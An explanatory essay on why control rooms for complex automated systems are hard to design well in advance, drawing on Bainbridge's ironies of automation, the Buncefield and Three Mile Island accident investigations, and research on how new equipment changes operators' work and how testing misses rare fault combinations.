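# Why good control rooms for complex automated systems are hard to design before they are used

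## What does a control room do, and what is left for the operator?

People use a control room to watch and direct a system that is too large, fast or dangerous to run by hand beside the machinery. Nuclear power stations, refineries and electricity grids have one, and an airliner's cockpit does the same job. Automatic equipment makes most of the moment-to-moment adjustments. The operator (the reactor operator, pilot or grid dispatcher responsible for the system) works with the system through an interface, which consists of displays, alarms, controls and written procedures. The sensors, logic and actuators behind the interface, which measure and drive the plant, are called the instrumentation and control.

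The study of how to fit such equipment to people, known as human factors, began in the Second World War. A US National Academies panel that reviewed nuclear safety research after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island recalled high-performance aircraft that nobody could fly safely until designers rebuilt the cockpits around the pilots' abilities. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) divides the period from 1940 to 1985 into three phases. Researchers first studied displays and controls, then the whole loop of information and action that runs through the operator, and then how computers could help the operator decide. The subject is still easiest to understand by starting with the loop.

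### One loop, from gauge to valve

Filling a fuel tank involves a simple control loop. A gauge (the sensor) measures the fuel level, and a screen in the control room (the display) shows it. The operator compares the level with the room left in the tank, decides when to stop, and gives a command. Valves (the actuators) then close, and the screen shows that the level has stopped rising (the feedback).

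On the night of 10 December 2005, this loop failed at nearly every point at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. The fullest account is *Buncefield*, a report by the Competent Authority, the British regulators for major accident hazards. At 03:05 the gauge on Tank 912 stuck, as it had 14 times since the end of August, and the reading on the screen stopped rising while petrol kept flowing in. Three high-level alarms depended on the same reading, so none sounded. A separate switch near the top of the tank should have shut the valves automatically, but it failed because the installers had left off the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. They apparently believed the padlock only deterred tampering.

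The depot also had only one screen for the gauging data, on which supervisors could view only one tank fully at a time, and the window for Tank 912 lay at or near the back of a stack of four others. Supervisors had to make judgements without flow readings for two of the three pipelines into the site, and shortly before the explosion the flow in one of those two rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. In theory they could work out the flow from how fast a tank filled, but the tank might be emptying into road tankers at the same time. The screen also showed a red emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected, and several supervisors did not know this. Petrol began to spill at 05:37, and the vapour exploded just after 06:01, injuring more than 40 people.

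The Competent Authority put most of the blame on management and maintenance. A better screen might have exposed the fault, although it would not have freed the gauge. Later versions of the same gauging system could raise an alarm when the level reading stayed still while fuel should have been arriving.

A bad sensor can also cause the opposite mistake, in which the crew tries to correct a plant that is running normally. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, judge control room projects using a manual called the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012). The manual describes a degraded sensor that makes a display look as if the process itself has gone wrong.

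### Supervision, awareness, modes and alarms

Driving with cruise control is a form of supervisory control. The driver chooses a speed, the car holds it, and the driver watches the road and brakes when necessary. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (1984), describe supervisory control as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. The operator is still responsible for the result but, most of the time, does not control the process by hand.

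Supervising well requires situation awareness, which is knowing what the system is doing, what that means and what it will do next. A driver about to change lanes needs to see the car behind, realise that it is closing fast, and foresee that it will be alongside in three seconds. A driver who only sees the car may still pull out. Similarly, an operator may see a correct reading on a screen without grasping what will follow from it.

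A mode is a state of the automation that determines what an input or display means. Caps lock, for example, changes what a keyboard's letter keys type, and a typist who has forgotten the setting often finds out from the result. In a plant, the mode can change because an operator selects a new one or because the plant itself moves into another state, such as from start-up to normal running. An operator who has missed the change can then take an action that was correct in the previous mode but is wrong in the current one.

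Alarms call attention to something the operator was not looking at. They work well one at a time, but in an alarm flood they arrive faster than operators can read and act on them. The National Academies panel used the example of a crew facing a sudden burst of alarms to show how many things affect whether people cope, including how quickly they can find and read the displays, how tired they are, how their shifts run and whether they trust the maintenance.

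Operators may also use alarms in ways the designers did not intend. At Buncefield, the supervisors relied on the high-level alarms to control the filling. Each of the eight used them differently, sometimes letting the level pass the first warnings because storage was short. They brought a small alarm clock into the control room, partly as an extra reminder that a tank was nearly full.

### Bainbridge's ironies

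A designer who considers people unreliable will want to automate as much as possible. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described two ironies in that attitude. First, designers also make errors, and these can become a major source of operating problems. Second, the operator is still left with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", an arbitrary collection for which the designer may have provided little support. These tasks are essentially watching the automation and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

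Operators need practice to take over from automatic control well. An experienced process operator brings a plant to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. Operators also usually take over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling.

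Operators also need knowledge, and people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge added that people gain useful knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

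The third requirement is an up-to-date picture of the plant, which Bainbridge called "working storage" and which is close to what later writers call situation awareness. It consists of the operator's conclusions and predictions about the plant rather than raw readings, and it takes time to build. In manually run plants, operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of the process. An operator who is called in by an alarm and has to act at once has no such picture and must decide with very little information.

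Watching is no easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. An alarm system therefore has to do the watching, but someone still has to notice when it fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it is beyond control, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

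Engineers give some decisions to a computer because it is quicker than a person and can take more factors into account. Bainbridge argued that operators cannot check such decisions as they happen. They can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, yet the computer may have been installed because human judgement was not good enough for the task. She concluded that if operators must follow the details, the computer has to use methods and a pace that they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient.

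Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Written procedures cannot cover everything either, and she thought it odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence to fill the gaps. She saw no role for a human rescuer in failures that unfold within seconds. In those cases, she argued, the automatic response must be reliable, and if engineers cannot make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Her last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may need the greatest spending on training.

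Most of this is reasoning, supported by scattered studies. The vigilance result was well established by 1983, but nobody had yet measured whether skill would be lost across generations. Her evidence also did not count against automation in general. In one comparison she cites, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but the autopilot did better in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator.

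*The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies her remark about procedures to human factors specialists, who tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability to remove by training, rules or design. It argues that few of those remedies would work without people who adapt. The alarm clock at Buncefield was one such adaptation. It helped supervisors cope with poor equipment, but it was also a sign, which managers missed, that the supervisors no longer trusted that equipment.

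### A wall of instruments or a screen

Older control rooms give each important measurement its own dial, gauge or strip-chart recorder, wired directly into a panel, and each control its own handle or button. Because everything stays visible in a fixed place, an operator can notice a needle out of position without calling up a display, and can tell what a colleague is working on from where they are standing. But each instrument mostly shows one raw measurement, so the operator has to combine several mentally, which the National Academies panel identified as a load on short-term memory and reasoning. The layout also cannot be changed to suit start-up or an emergency.

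A computer workstation can combine information for operators. It can plot trends, show the limits that apply at the current stage of a process, and leave out whatever the current task does not need. But operators see only what they call up, so they lose a view that is always on display. The same panel noted that a crew member may know exactly what information is needed and still fail to get it out of the computer. It also asked practical questions that matter in an emergency, such as how long the screen takes to redraw and from how far away people can read it.

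Bainbridge also warned that a display ideal for normal operation can disguise the start of abnormal conditions. She advised against making operators switch between screens while making a single decision, and wanted at least one permanent source for each kind of information that they cannot easily work out from another kind. Operators who are used to computer displays may also struggle when the displays fail. At Buncefield, one computer with no backup ran the entire gauging system. Bainbridge passed on a suggestion, which she called "ironic but sensible", to wire the main readings directly and leave the fine detail to software. She also speculated that a display so clear that it requires no thought might teach operators less about the plant.

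Reviewers today still have to deal with both analogue and on-screen equipment. *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026), the NRC's current guidelines on interfaces, keeps a section on analogue displays and controls alongside sections covering on-screen controls and failed displays. Its one new section covers how all these parts work together for a crew, including displays the whole crew can see. A wall of instruments gave crews that shared view without anyone having to design it.

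### From task analysis to service

Control room projects follow roughly the same course in most industries. The stages below simplify the twelve elements in the NRC manual.

| Stage | What happens | Who meets the design for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Task analysis | Analysts list the alarms, information and controls that each human task needs | Analysts and designers, with reports of problems at earlier plants |
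| Design | Designers produce screens, panels and procedures, and compare options such as a mouse and a touch screen | Test participants, who try parts of the interface |
| Simulator trials | Crews run the complete design through scenarios, a test known as integrated system validation | A sample of licensed operators |
| Commissioning | Engineers install the equipment, check it against the tested design and start the plant | The plant's own operators and maintenance staff, now with real machinery behind the displays |
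| Service | The plant runs, and its owner monitors how well people perform | Every shift, and in time recruits who never used the older equipment |

The order varies somewhat. Many operators first use a new interface in training, on the same simulator used for the trials. When a plant modernises an existing control room, the NRC wants its staff involved from the time requirements are set, because they know how people use the old equipment, including in ways its designers never intended. A new plant may not yet have a crew to ask. Smaller changes go through fewer of the twelve elements, and the agency's latest interim guidance, *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026), is about fitting the size of the review to the project.

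For the simulator trials, the manual calls for testers who are like the people who will run the plant, which rules out instructors and engineers, and who had no part in the design. These rules are sensible, but they apply when the design is nearly complete. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, many engineering organisations leave interface problems until late in development, and changes usually cost too much once they have fixed a system's configuration. A full crew therefore tends to get its first proper look at a control room when its objections are most expensive to act on.

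## What did the Three Mile Island accident show about its control room?

Three Mile Island is a nuclear power station on a river island near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, a valve in its second unit stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours, which extensively damaged the reactor's core. Two official investigations reconstructed what the crew had in front of them. John Kemeny chaired one, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hired the Essex Corporation to carry out the other, a study of the accident's human factors, which Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980) published as *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*.

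In a reactor of this type, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds water with steam above it, keeps the pressure high enough to stop the reactor's own water from boiling. If the pressure rises too far, a relief valve on top of the tank opens. Instruments measured the water level in the pressurizer but not in the core, so the operators used the pressurizer level to judge whether the core had enough water.

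### What the crew could see

Just after 4:00 a.m. the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped, and the turbine shut down. Pressure in the reactor rose and the relief valve opened, as it should have. After eight seconds the reactor shut down automatically, although the fuel kept producing about 6% of its former heat. The pressure then dropped, and the valve should have closed at 13 seconds, but it stuck open.

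The President's Commission found that the valve's red light on the control panel showed only the control system's command. The light came on when the system signaled the valve to open and went out when the system signaled it to close. When the light went out during the accident, the crew took it to mean that the valve had shut. A burnt-out bulb would have looked the same, and the panel had no way to test the lamp.

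Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the emergency feedwater pumps were running. A valve was closed on each of the two emergency lines, so no water was reaching the steam generators, but he missed the two lights showing that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody knows why he missed the other. The steam generators had boiled dry by the time Craig Faust, one of the two control room operators, opened the valves at about eight minutes.

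By then more than 100 alarms had gone off. The room had over 750 alarm lights, with no ranking by importance and no separate alarm for a reactor shutdown. Faust said afterwards that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it "wasn't giving us any useful information." The printer that listed the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind events and at one point jammed.

The most damaging misunderstanding was about the water level in the pressurizer. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and sent about 1,000 gallons a minute into the reactor system. The crew could see the pressure falling and the pressurizer level rising. Their procedures and training described a leak as a fall in both. But this leak was at the top of the pressurizer, so water moved up into the tank while the whole system was losing it. The operators had also learned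 never to let the tank fill completely, because the pressure then becomes hard to control. After about two and a half minutes, Edward Frederick, the other operator, shut down one emergency pump and cut the flow from the second to less than 100 gallons a minute. A minute or so later, water in the reactor began turning to steam, which pushed more water into the pressurizer. Gauges showed the temperature and pressure separately, but nothing showed directly that water would boil at those readings.

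Another clue was the temperature of the pipe beyond the relief valve. It reached 285°F, but William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered readings of around 230°F. He attributed them to heat left over from the valve's normal opening. The two official accounts differ on how much guidance the crew had. One emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign of an open valve, and another called for closing a backup valve at 130°F, although Malone and colleagues wrote that the operators had no real guidance on how hot was too hot. A leaking valve had kept the pipe close to 200°F in ordinary running, so the crew had grown used to readings that the procedures treated as warnings.

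The escaping water went first to a drain tank, whose safety disc burst at 4:15. The gauges for that tank were on a panel outside the main operating area and kept no chart, so an operator who walked over to them could read the current value but not the trend. An alarm had already signalled at 4:11 that water was collecting under the reactor. The crew later suspected that one of the steam generators was leaking and isolated that generator. The pressure in the reactor building then fell slightly, which seemed to confirm the wrong diagnosis.

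Shortly after 5:00 the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. The vibration gauges were seven feet up on a back panel, about 20 feet from the pump controls. The operators shut off two pumps at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41. At 6:22 they closed the backup valve, 142 minutes after the relief valve opened (Malone and colleagues put it at 138 minutes). Witnesses disagreed about who suggested closing it. Frederick credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but also said that the crew had run out of other ideas. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core's height may have been out of the water, and the operators didn't turn the emergency pumps back up until nearly an hour after they closed the valve.

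### The Essex evaluation

Malone and colleagues studied the first 150 minutes of the accident. They built a full-size copy of the control room from 280 photographs mounted on foam boards, and operators who had been on duty walked through what they had done. The team then compared the panels that had mattered in the accident with checklists that the US Army used to test equipment. On three sections of the main panel, the displays failed 137 of the 150 criteria that applied. The team chose those sections for their part in the accident, so the figure does not describe the whole room.

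To find out whether this was normal for control rooms of that time, the team visited two plants of the same age, Calvert Cliffs 1 in Maryland and Oconee 3 in South Carolina. It checked which displays would be visible to a man shorter than 95% of men. At Three Mile Island, the consoles would block his view of 503 of the 1,900 displays on the upright panels behind them, compared with two at Oconee and none at Calvert Cliffs. Red had 14 meanings at Three Mile Island, six at Calvert Cliffs and four at Oconee.

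Operators had made 800 changes to the labels at Three Mile Island, which Malone and colleagues treated as a sign of poor design. But in random samples of 100 components per plant, operators had added to or altered 43% of the labels at Three Mile Island and 65% at Calvert Cliffs, so either Calvert Cliffs had worse labels or its staff were freer to improve them.

None of the three projects, Three Mile Island, Calvert Cliffs and Oconee, employed a trained human factors specialist. But Calvert Cliffs and Oconee built mock-ups of their panels during design, and managers at Calvert Cliffs held meetings around theirs for 15 to 18 months. The room at Three Mile Island began as a design for another site, Oyster Creek in New Jersey, and an outside engineering firm, Burns and Roe, did almost all the work. Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, suggested making its part of the panels match its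 training simulator, but Burns and Roe refused.

The room also met all the nuclear standards on human factors, mandatory and voluntary, that the team found for 1967 to 1973. One, from 1968, called for a continuous indication in the control room whenever someone had disabled a protective system. The industry and its regulator read this as covering only the system that shuts down the reactor, not other safety equipment.

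### Which flaws broke known rules?

The light for the relief valve violated a US military standard, though not a nuclear one. The standard forbade designers to use an unlit lamp to mean that something was ready or complete, and required displays to show the actual state of the equipment, not just the command sent to it. The hidden gauges and the haphazard order of the controls also went against advice that, according to Malone and colleagues, was widely available by the late 1960s. Someone with a checklist could have found these faults before the accident.

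Many of the control room's design flaws had little to do with the damage. The switches for the pressurizer heaters ran 3, 2, 1 in one row and 5, 4 in the next, with the manual and automatic positions reversed between rows, but Malone and colleagues traced none of the crew's main errors to this layout. Even the eight minutes without emergency feedwater had no significant effect on the outcome, although they added to the confusion. Malone and colleagues suspected that the layout of the feedwater panel also caused a later mistake, when an operator sent water to the isolated steam generator and let the other boil dry. They inferred this from the positions of the controls, so it is plausible but not certain.

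The pressurizer gauge is harder to fault. It measured the level in the tank correctly, and the crew's rule of thumb would have worked for a leak almost anywhere else. Testing whether operators could read and reach the instruments would not have exposed the problem. Designers would have had to imagine a leak at the top of the tank and work out what each instrument would show. The President's Commission suggested that designers had concentrated on large pipe breaks, which leave operators little time to act, and had neglected small leaks that develop slowly. It thought the control room might be adequate for normal operation.

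The drain tank gauges are an intermediate case. They were on a back panel, which may have seemed reasonable because they mattered only if the relief valve failed. But the plant's own emergency procedure listed their readings as primary symptoms of that failure. Anyone who had walked through the procedure at the panels would have noticed that it sent the operator to the back panel.

### Davis-Besse and the missing warning

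The leak at Three Mile Island in 1979 was foreseeable because a similar one had already happened. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. As at Three Mile Island, the pressurizer level rose and the operators turned off the emergency cooling. The core was not damaged because the plant was running at low power and the crew found the open valve after about 20 minutes.

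A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox realised that the same mistake could be very serious in other circumstances. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, he wrote a memorandum urging that operators be given clear instructions about it, but they received none. The President's Commission blamed a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised safety questions, and sometimes studied them, without settling them or telling those who most needed to know. It found the same pattern inside the NRC, where staff had warned that operators might respond wrongly to certain small leaks. The problem was therefore new to the crew at Three Mile Island. George Kunder, a senior technical manager called in that morning, said he had never seen the level so high with the pressure so low.

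A different crew had made the same error at the Davis-Besse plant, which weakens any explanation that blames the Three Mile Island accident on four unusually poor operators. But the earlier incident doesn't entirely clear the Three Mile Island crew, because the Davis-Besse operators found the stuck-open valve much sooner.

### How the Kemeny Commission divided the responsibility

The commission accepted that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, and it called their actions the major factor in making the accident serious. It explained those actions by pointing to poor training for serious accidents, confusing procedures, the failure to pass on earlier lessons, and the control room. It held the utility, its suppliers and the NRC responsible for these shortcomings, but did not say how much each had contributed. Not all the commissioners wanted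 to modernise control rooms completely, but they agreed that a few fairly cheap changes would have made the accident much easier to manage.

Malone and colleagues went further in the operators' defence and concluded that the errors "were not due to operator deficiencies". The shift supervisor had the highest score of any operator at the plant in the latest requalification exam, and the two control room operators were in the top half. Only 5% of training time was spent on simulators, yet the training programme met every government requirement. Malone and colleagues did concede that the crew lacked the knowledge to diagnose the fault. The two investigations agreed on most of the facts but differed over whether to call an action an operator's error when training and instruments had led the operator to it.

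### Reviews, new displays and a later criticism

After the accident, the NRC required every commercial nuclear plant in the United States, including those under construction, to review the design of its control room. The guidelines for those reviews were an early edition of the ones O'Hara and colleagues updated in 2026. Plants with this type of reactor also had to install instruments to detect the water level in the reactor itself. Each control room needed a safety parameter display, a console that brings together the main measurements operators need to judge whether the plant is safe.

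According to the NRC's *Task I.D*, the agency's record of this work, staff checked the displays at 57 units and found that a large percentage of the designs did not meet the requirements. The NRC had written those requirements in general terms to leave plants some freedom. In 1989, ten years after the accident, it was still sending out examples of acceptable and unacceptable designs.

The agency also considered requiring more plants to show continuously which safety equipment was out of service, partly to catch valves that maintenance workers had left in the wrong position. It estimated the cost at $48.6 million. The estimated benefit depended mainly on a guess by the agency's staff that the display would reduce operator error by about 2% on average, and they admitted that the true figure could be very different. They closed the issue without adding a requirement.

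The National Academies panel later argued that the industry and the NRC had learned too narrow a lesson. It distinguished a "situational surprise", which people can deal with using what they already know, from a "fundamental surprise", which shows that their picture of the world was wrong. The panel considered Three Mile Island a fundamental surprise but thought the response suited a situational one, because it applied technical solutions to human problems. Better control panels would not fix poor management, bad maintenance or a regulator that failed to pass on warnings. The panel was arguing for wider research, and it offered no accident figures to show that the new equipment had failed. But the Davis-Besse memorandum supports its point, since no change to the control panels would have delivered the memorandum to the crew.

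The panel also had doubts about the new computer screens, partly because operators can fail to get the information they need from them. *Human-System Interface Design*, a chapter of the same National Academies report, describes a control room that replaced its fixed alarm tiles with a computer list in chronological order. Operators could no longer see patterns in the positions of the lit tiles, and the plant had to go back to them. By the time of the report, most US control rooms had a computer display or would soon have one, but the panel found that nobody had drawn useful lessons from how the first ones worked in practice.

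## Why do designers miss flaws that operators later find?

The engineers who replaced one plant's alarm tiles with a computer list presumably did not realise how much the operators relied on the tiles' positions. Designers sometimes miss something like this because the new equipment changes the work in ways that nobody could have observed beforehand. In other cases the information was available, but the designers did not ask for it, or asked too late to use it.

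### When the new tool changes the job

Designers usually start by studying how people work now. The new equipment will change that work, so some of what they learn will be out of date by the time the equipment is in use. David Woods and Sidney Dekker, who studied plans for future air traffic control, named this the envisioned world problem in 2000. They observed that people hold several different versions of a future system at once and leave the details of daily work vague. The plans also depart from what research has shown about similar changes, and their supporters become too confident that the system will have only the effects they want.

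Under free flight, a proposal of the 1990s, pilots would choose their own course, height and speed and take more responsibility for keeping clear of other aircraft. Controllers would stop directing each aircraft and step in only for exceptions, so supporters expected them to have less routine work. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) traces the idea of handling only exceptions to the management writer Frederick Taylor. In 1911 he advised that managers should see only condensed reports in which an assistant had already marked the exceptions, a job that free flight would give to a computer.

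Nobody had built such a system, so Dekker and Woods could not watch anyone using it. They taught the proposed rules to working controllers, pilots and airline dispatchers, and gave them "future incidents" to resolve together. Each incident was a failure or near miss that could happen in any era of air traffic control, such as a lost communication system, a line of thunderstorms or a cabin losing pressure.

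The controllers had trouble whether they stepped in early or late. If they stepped in early, they had little evidence to justify taking authority back from the pilots, they reduced how much traffic the airspace could carry, and they added to their own workload. If they waited, they took over a situation that was already getting worse. A computer that flags exceptions does not solve this, because someone has to choose the threshold, and Dekker and Woods found that it is usually set too early or too late. Converging aircraft are easy to detect, but whether a controller should step in depends on how well the pilots are handling the problem, which is much harder to measure.

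Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors could see little of what the automatic control was doing. The supervisors did not know how their own actions would interfere with its corrections, and they often let faults grow.

The free flight study found a serious problem in a system that had not been built, which is encouraging for designers. Dekker and Woods argued that such tests are worth doing early, while the plans are still incomplete, because designs become harder to change as a project goes on. They thought the results could be valid without realistic equipment, as long as the problems were real and the participants were experts.

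But the participants were experts in the old system and beginners in the new one. *Development of Rasmussen's risk management framework for analysing multi-level sociotechnical influences* (2022) points out that nobody can fully know in advance what habits people will form as they get used to a technology. It adds that the method works best when designers have a specific, fairly well-defined proposal. Future incidents can expose a conflict in a system's rules, but they are less likely to expose a shortcut that crews will adopt after a few years of use.

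Some parts of a future job are easier to foresee because physics determines them. A radio message takes about 4 to 20 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are, so planners can already tell that controllers on Earth will not be able to talk an astronaut there through a sudden emergency, whatever software the crew has.

### Carroll's task-artifact cycle

The work keeps changing after the equipment enters service. John Carroll, who studies how people use computers, and his colleague Mary Beth Rosson described this in 1992 as the task-artifact cycle. People's tasks create a need for a tool, or artifact. Designers build it, using it changes how people work, and the new way of working creates new needs.

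Suppose grid dispatchers telephone substations every hour for readings. A designer gives them a screen with live figures, and the calls stop. But the dispatchers had also been learning from the calls which lines had repair crews on them. The screen works as the designer intended, but the dispatchers now need another way to find out where the crews are, a need that did not exist before the screen replaced the calls.

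Carroll (1997), in *Human-Computer Interaction*, used Herbert Simon's example of an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path looks complicated, but most of its shape comes from the beach. Similarly, technology is part of the environment that shapes how people work. A designer who watches operators in an old control room is partly seeing the effects of the old equipment, and some apparent human habits will disappear when that equipment is replaced.

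Carroll and Rosson suggested treating a design as a set of claims about its users. For example, an animated demonstration in a programming tool rests on the claim that it will motivate learners, although it may also leave them passive. A team that writes such claims down can later check which were wrong. Carroll also cites Fred Brooks, who managed development of the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers, one of the largest and most carefully planned software projects of its time. Brooks concluded that designers should "plan to throw one away". Discarding a first version is much less practical for a control room wired to a reactor than for a program, but a team can still build and discard a mock-up.

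The cycle is well established as a description of what happens, but it explains particular flaws poorly. It does not predict which habits will change or by how much, and almost any surprise after start-up can be made to fit it. It also has little to do with flaws present on the first day, such as a gauge that nobody can see from the controls.

### Work as imagined and work as done

Designers can also be wrong about the work people do now. *The ironies of human factors* distinguishes work as imagined, which is how people assume a job is or should be done, from work as done, which is what actually happens. Procedures and job descriptions record work as imagined, so a designer who relies on them may build an interface that doesn't fit the work operators do.

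The paper takes an example from Richard Cook and David Woods's 1996 study of new monitoring equipment in operating theatres. The patients were on cardiopulmonary bypass, in which a machine takes over from the heart and lungs, and the anaesthetic teams had to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. To do this, they had to set up the display themselves before each operation. Technicians plugged in the cables, labelled each channel, set the sensors to zero, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and brought up that window on the screen. Staff began to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to rebuild it every time.

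A visitor who arrived after set-up would have seen a suitable display and a team using it without difficulty. Workarounds like this protect the patient, but they hide the flaw from the people who could correct it. The designer may hear no complaints because the staff no longer see the extra steps as a problem.

*Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes a double bind that written procedures create for operators. They may follow a procedure when the situation requires them to depart from it, or they may depart from it and get the change wrong. An interface that makes only the official sequence easy doesn't help them avoid either mistake. To help, its designers would need to know when experienced operators leave the sequence and what information they look for when they do.

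Designers can narrow the gap by observing operators at work. Carroll notes that field studies often reveal circumstances that users are unaware of, so interviews are not enough. Observation also has limits, because it cannot supply the insights that users contribute when they take part in the design. *The ironies of human factors* argues that some gap will always remain, because work is complex, imagination is limited and people customarily learn from failures instead of from work that goes well. Organisations could change that custom. The paper does not measure the remaining gap. If it is small, it does not excuse designers for missing flaws they could have found by visiting the workplace.

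### Rare combinations of faults

Some flaws mislead operators only when several things have gone wrong at once. If a plant has 40 components that can each fail, there are 780 possible pairs of failures and 9,880 possible triples. Testers run perhaps a few dozen scenarios in a trial campaign. Thirty scenarios would cover less than 4% of the pairs, or about 0.3% of the triples. At two hours each, running every triple once would take more than two years of continuous testing. This estimate leaves out the order of the failures, and three components can fail in six different orders.

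Crews in service will meet combinations of outages that nobody tried in the simulator, because each combination is rare but there are many of them. If a plant has 40 components, and each is out of action for a thousandth of the time, independently of the others, a given pair is out together for only a millionth of the time. But there are 780 pairs, so the plant will have at least two components out of action for nearly seven hours a year on average. Fifty such plants would together spend about two weeks a year in that condition.

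Testers can reduce the number of scenarios by grouping similar faults. A pump may stop because its motor burns out, its circuit breaker trips or its power cable fails. If the crew sees the same loss of flow and should start the spare pump in each case, one scenario can represent all three. Sorting the 40 components into eight groups makes the number of scenarios manageable.

| Failures at the same time | Combinations of 40 components | Combinations of 8 groups |
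|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 8 |
| Two | 780 | 28 |
| Three | 9,880 | 56 |

The last column counts only failures in different groups. A few dozen scenarios could cover every pair in it.

Grouping works only if the faults in a group look the same to the operator. An engineer might reasonably have put all small leaks from a reactor into one group, since they all drain water from the core. But at Three Mile Island, the leak at the top of the pressurizer did not look like a leak to the crew. Testers who had seen a crew handle a leaking pipe perfectly in a trial would have been falsely confident that operators could handle the pressurizer leak too.

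Grouping also fails when components have a hidden connection. In a common-cause failure, one fault disables several supposedly independent channels at once. At Buncefield, the gauge and three of the alarms on Tank 912 all depended on one reading, so all four failed together whenever the gauge stuck, as it often did. An analyst who treated them as four independent devices, each out of action for a thousandth of the time, would have expected all four to be out together for only a trillionth of the time.

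Testing is more useful than these figures make it look, because testers choose scenarios that are difficult or informative, and an interface that misleads a crew in one combination will often mislead it in many others. Simulating a single stuck valve could have exposed the misleading relief valve light at Three Mile Island. The most harmful combinations are those in which one fault conceals another or leads operators to a wrong diagnosis, and even a careful list of scenarios will not include them all. *Development of Rasmussen's risk management framework* therefore favours designing around limits that hold in every situation. Ecological interface design, which displays the physical constraints on a system, follows the same reasoning.

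### Late users, fixed requirements and split contracts

Carroll reports that studies of designers at work found they often took one requirement at a time, imagined someone using the system, tried a partial solution and then went back, sometimes to redefine the whole problem. They often had to design something before they could understand the problem. Software engineers of the 1970s commonly described development instead as a waterfall, in which a team finishes each stage and hands over a full specification before starting the next. A team that works this way fixes its requirements at the start, when it knows least about the problem.

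A design may be fixed early because a supplier cannot easily give a firm price for one that keeps changing, and a regulator needs to know which design it is approving. But users then have to judge the design from a sketch, while changes are still cheap. Problems with the pace of work are especially likely to appear late, because engineers may not see them until they first connect the parts of the system.

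Carroll describes how this affected human factors specialists in the software industry, who tested systems during development or, more typically, after it. Their experiments cost too much and revealed too little to guide a redesign, so they could do little more than approve a product or delay it, and developers often saw them as a bureaucratic obstacle. In *Human Factors Certification in the Development of Future Air Traffic Control Systems*, Evans, who worked for the UK aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, similarly argued that certification cannot simply be applied to a finished product and that designers need the standards from the beginning.

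Users can take part early in the design process, as an older example shows. When the industrial designer Henry Dreyfuss worked on aircraft interiors for Lockheed, he sent two associates back and forth across the United States on commercial flights to record passengers' experiences. They found people baffled by needlessly unusual water taps. Dreyfuss's team then built a mock-up in a Manhattan warehouse and hired a planeload of people to spend ten hours in it, storing luggage, eating meals and using the lavatories. The team could correct the seats, storage and door latches cheaply. The comparison with a control room is limited because passengers do not have to diagnose faults, but ten hours of ordinary use will expose flaws that a short demonstration would not.

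Contracts can also cause flaws, because each firm may meet its own specification and still leave the crew with parts that do not fit together. At Three Mile Island, two firms disagreed over matching the panels to the training simulator, and neither would have to run the plant with the result.

Users sometimes disagree with each other too. Carroll notes that some of the most serious conflicts over new systems arise between groups of users, such as managers and the people who report to them, and that a system may require extra work from people who do not benefit from it. A project that involves users early but consults only one group can still miss what the others need.

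### Could designers have avoided these flaws?

People who blame poor practice can accept the points above about uncertainty and still argue that designers seldom reach the limits of what they could have known, and too often call problems unpredictable when nobody looked for them. The control room at Three Mile Island broke ergonomic rules that had already been published. Designers at Calvert Cliffs and Oconee knew no more about the future, yet they built mock-ups and almost entirely avoided the hidden displays. Bainbridge explained why people who mostly monitor are badly placed to take over in 1983, 16 years before Dekker and Woods published their results on free flight. Dekker and Woods themselves needed only some experts and well-chosen incidents to find a flaw in a system that nobody had built.

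Carroll cites studies in which only four or five test users found 80% of a product's usability problems. So few might be enough because, if a problem affects three users in ten, the chance that at least one of five users runs into it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

These small tests are much better at finding common flaws than rare ones. By the same arithmetic, if a problem affects one user in a hundred, five users have only a 5% chance of finding it. The 80% is also a share of known problems only, so it excludes those that remain hidden until a product has been in use for years.

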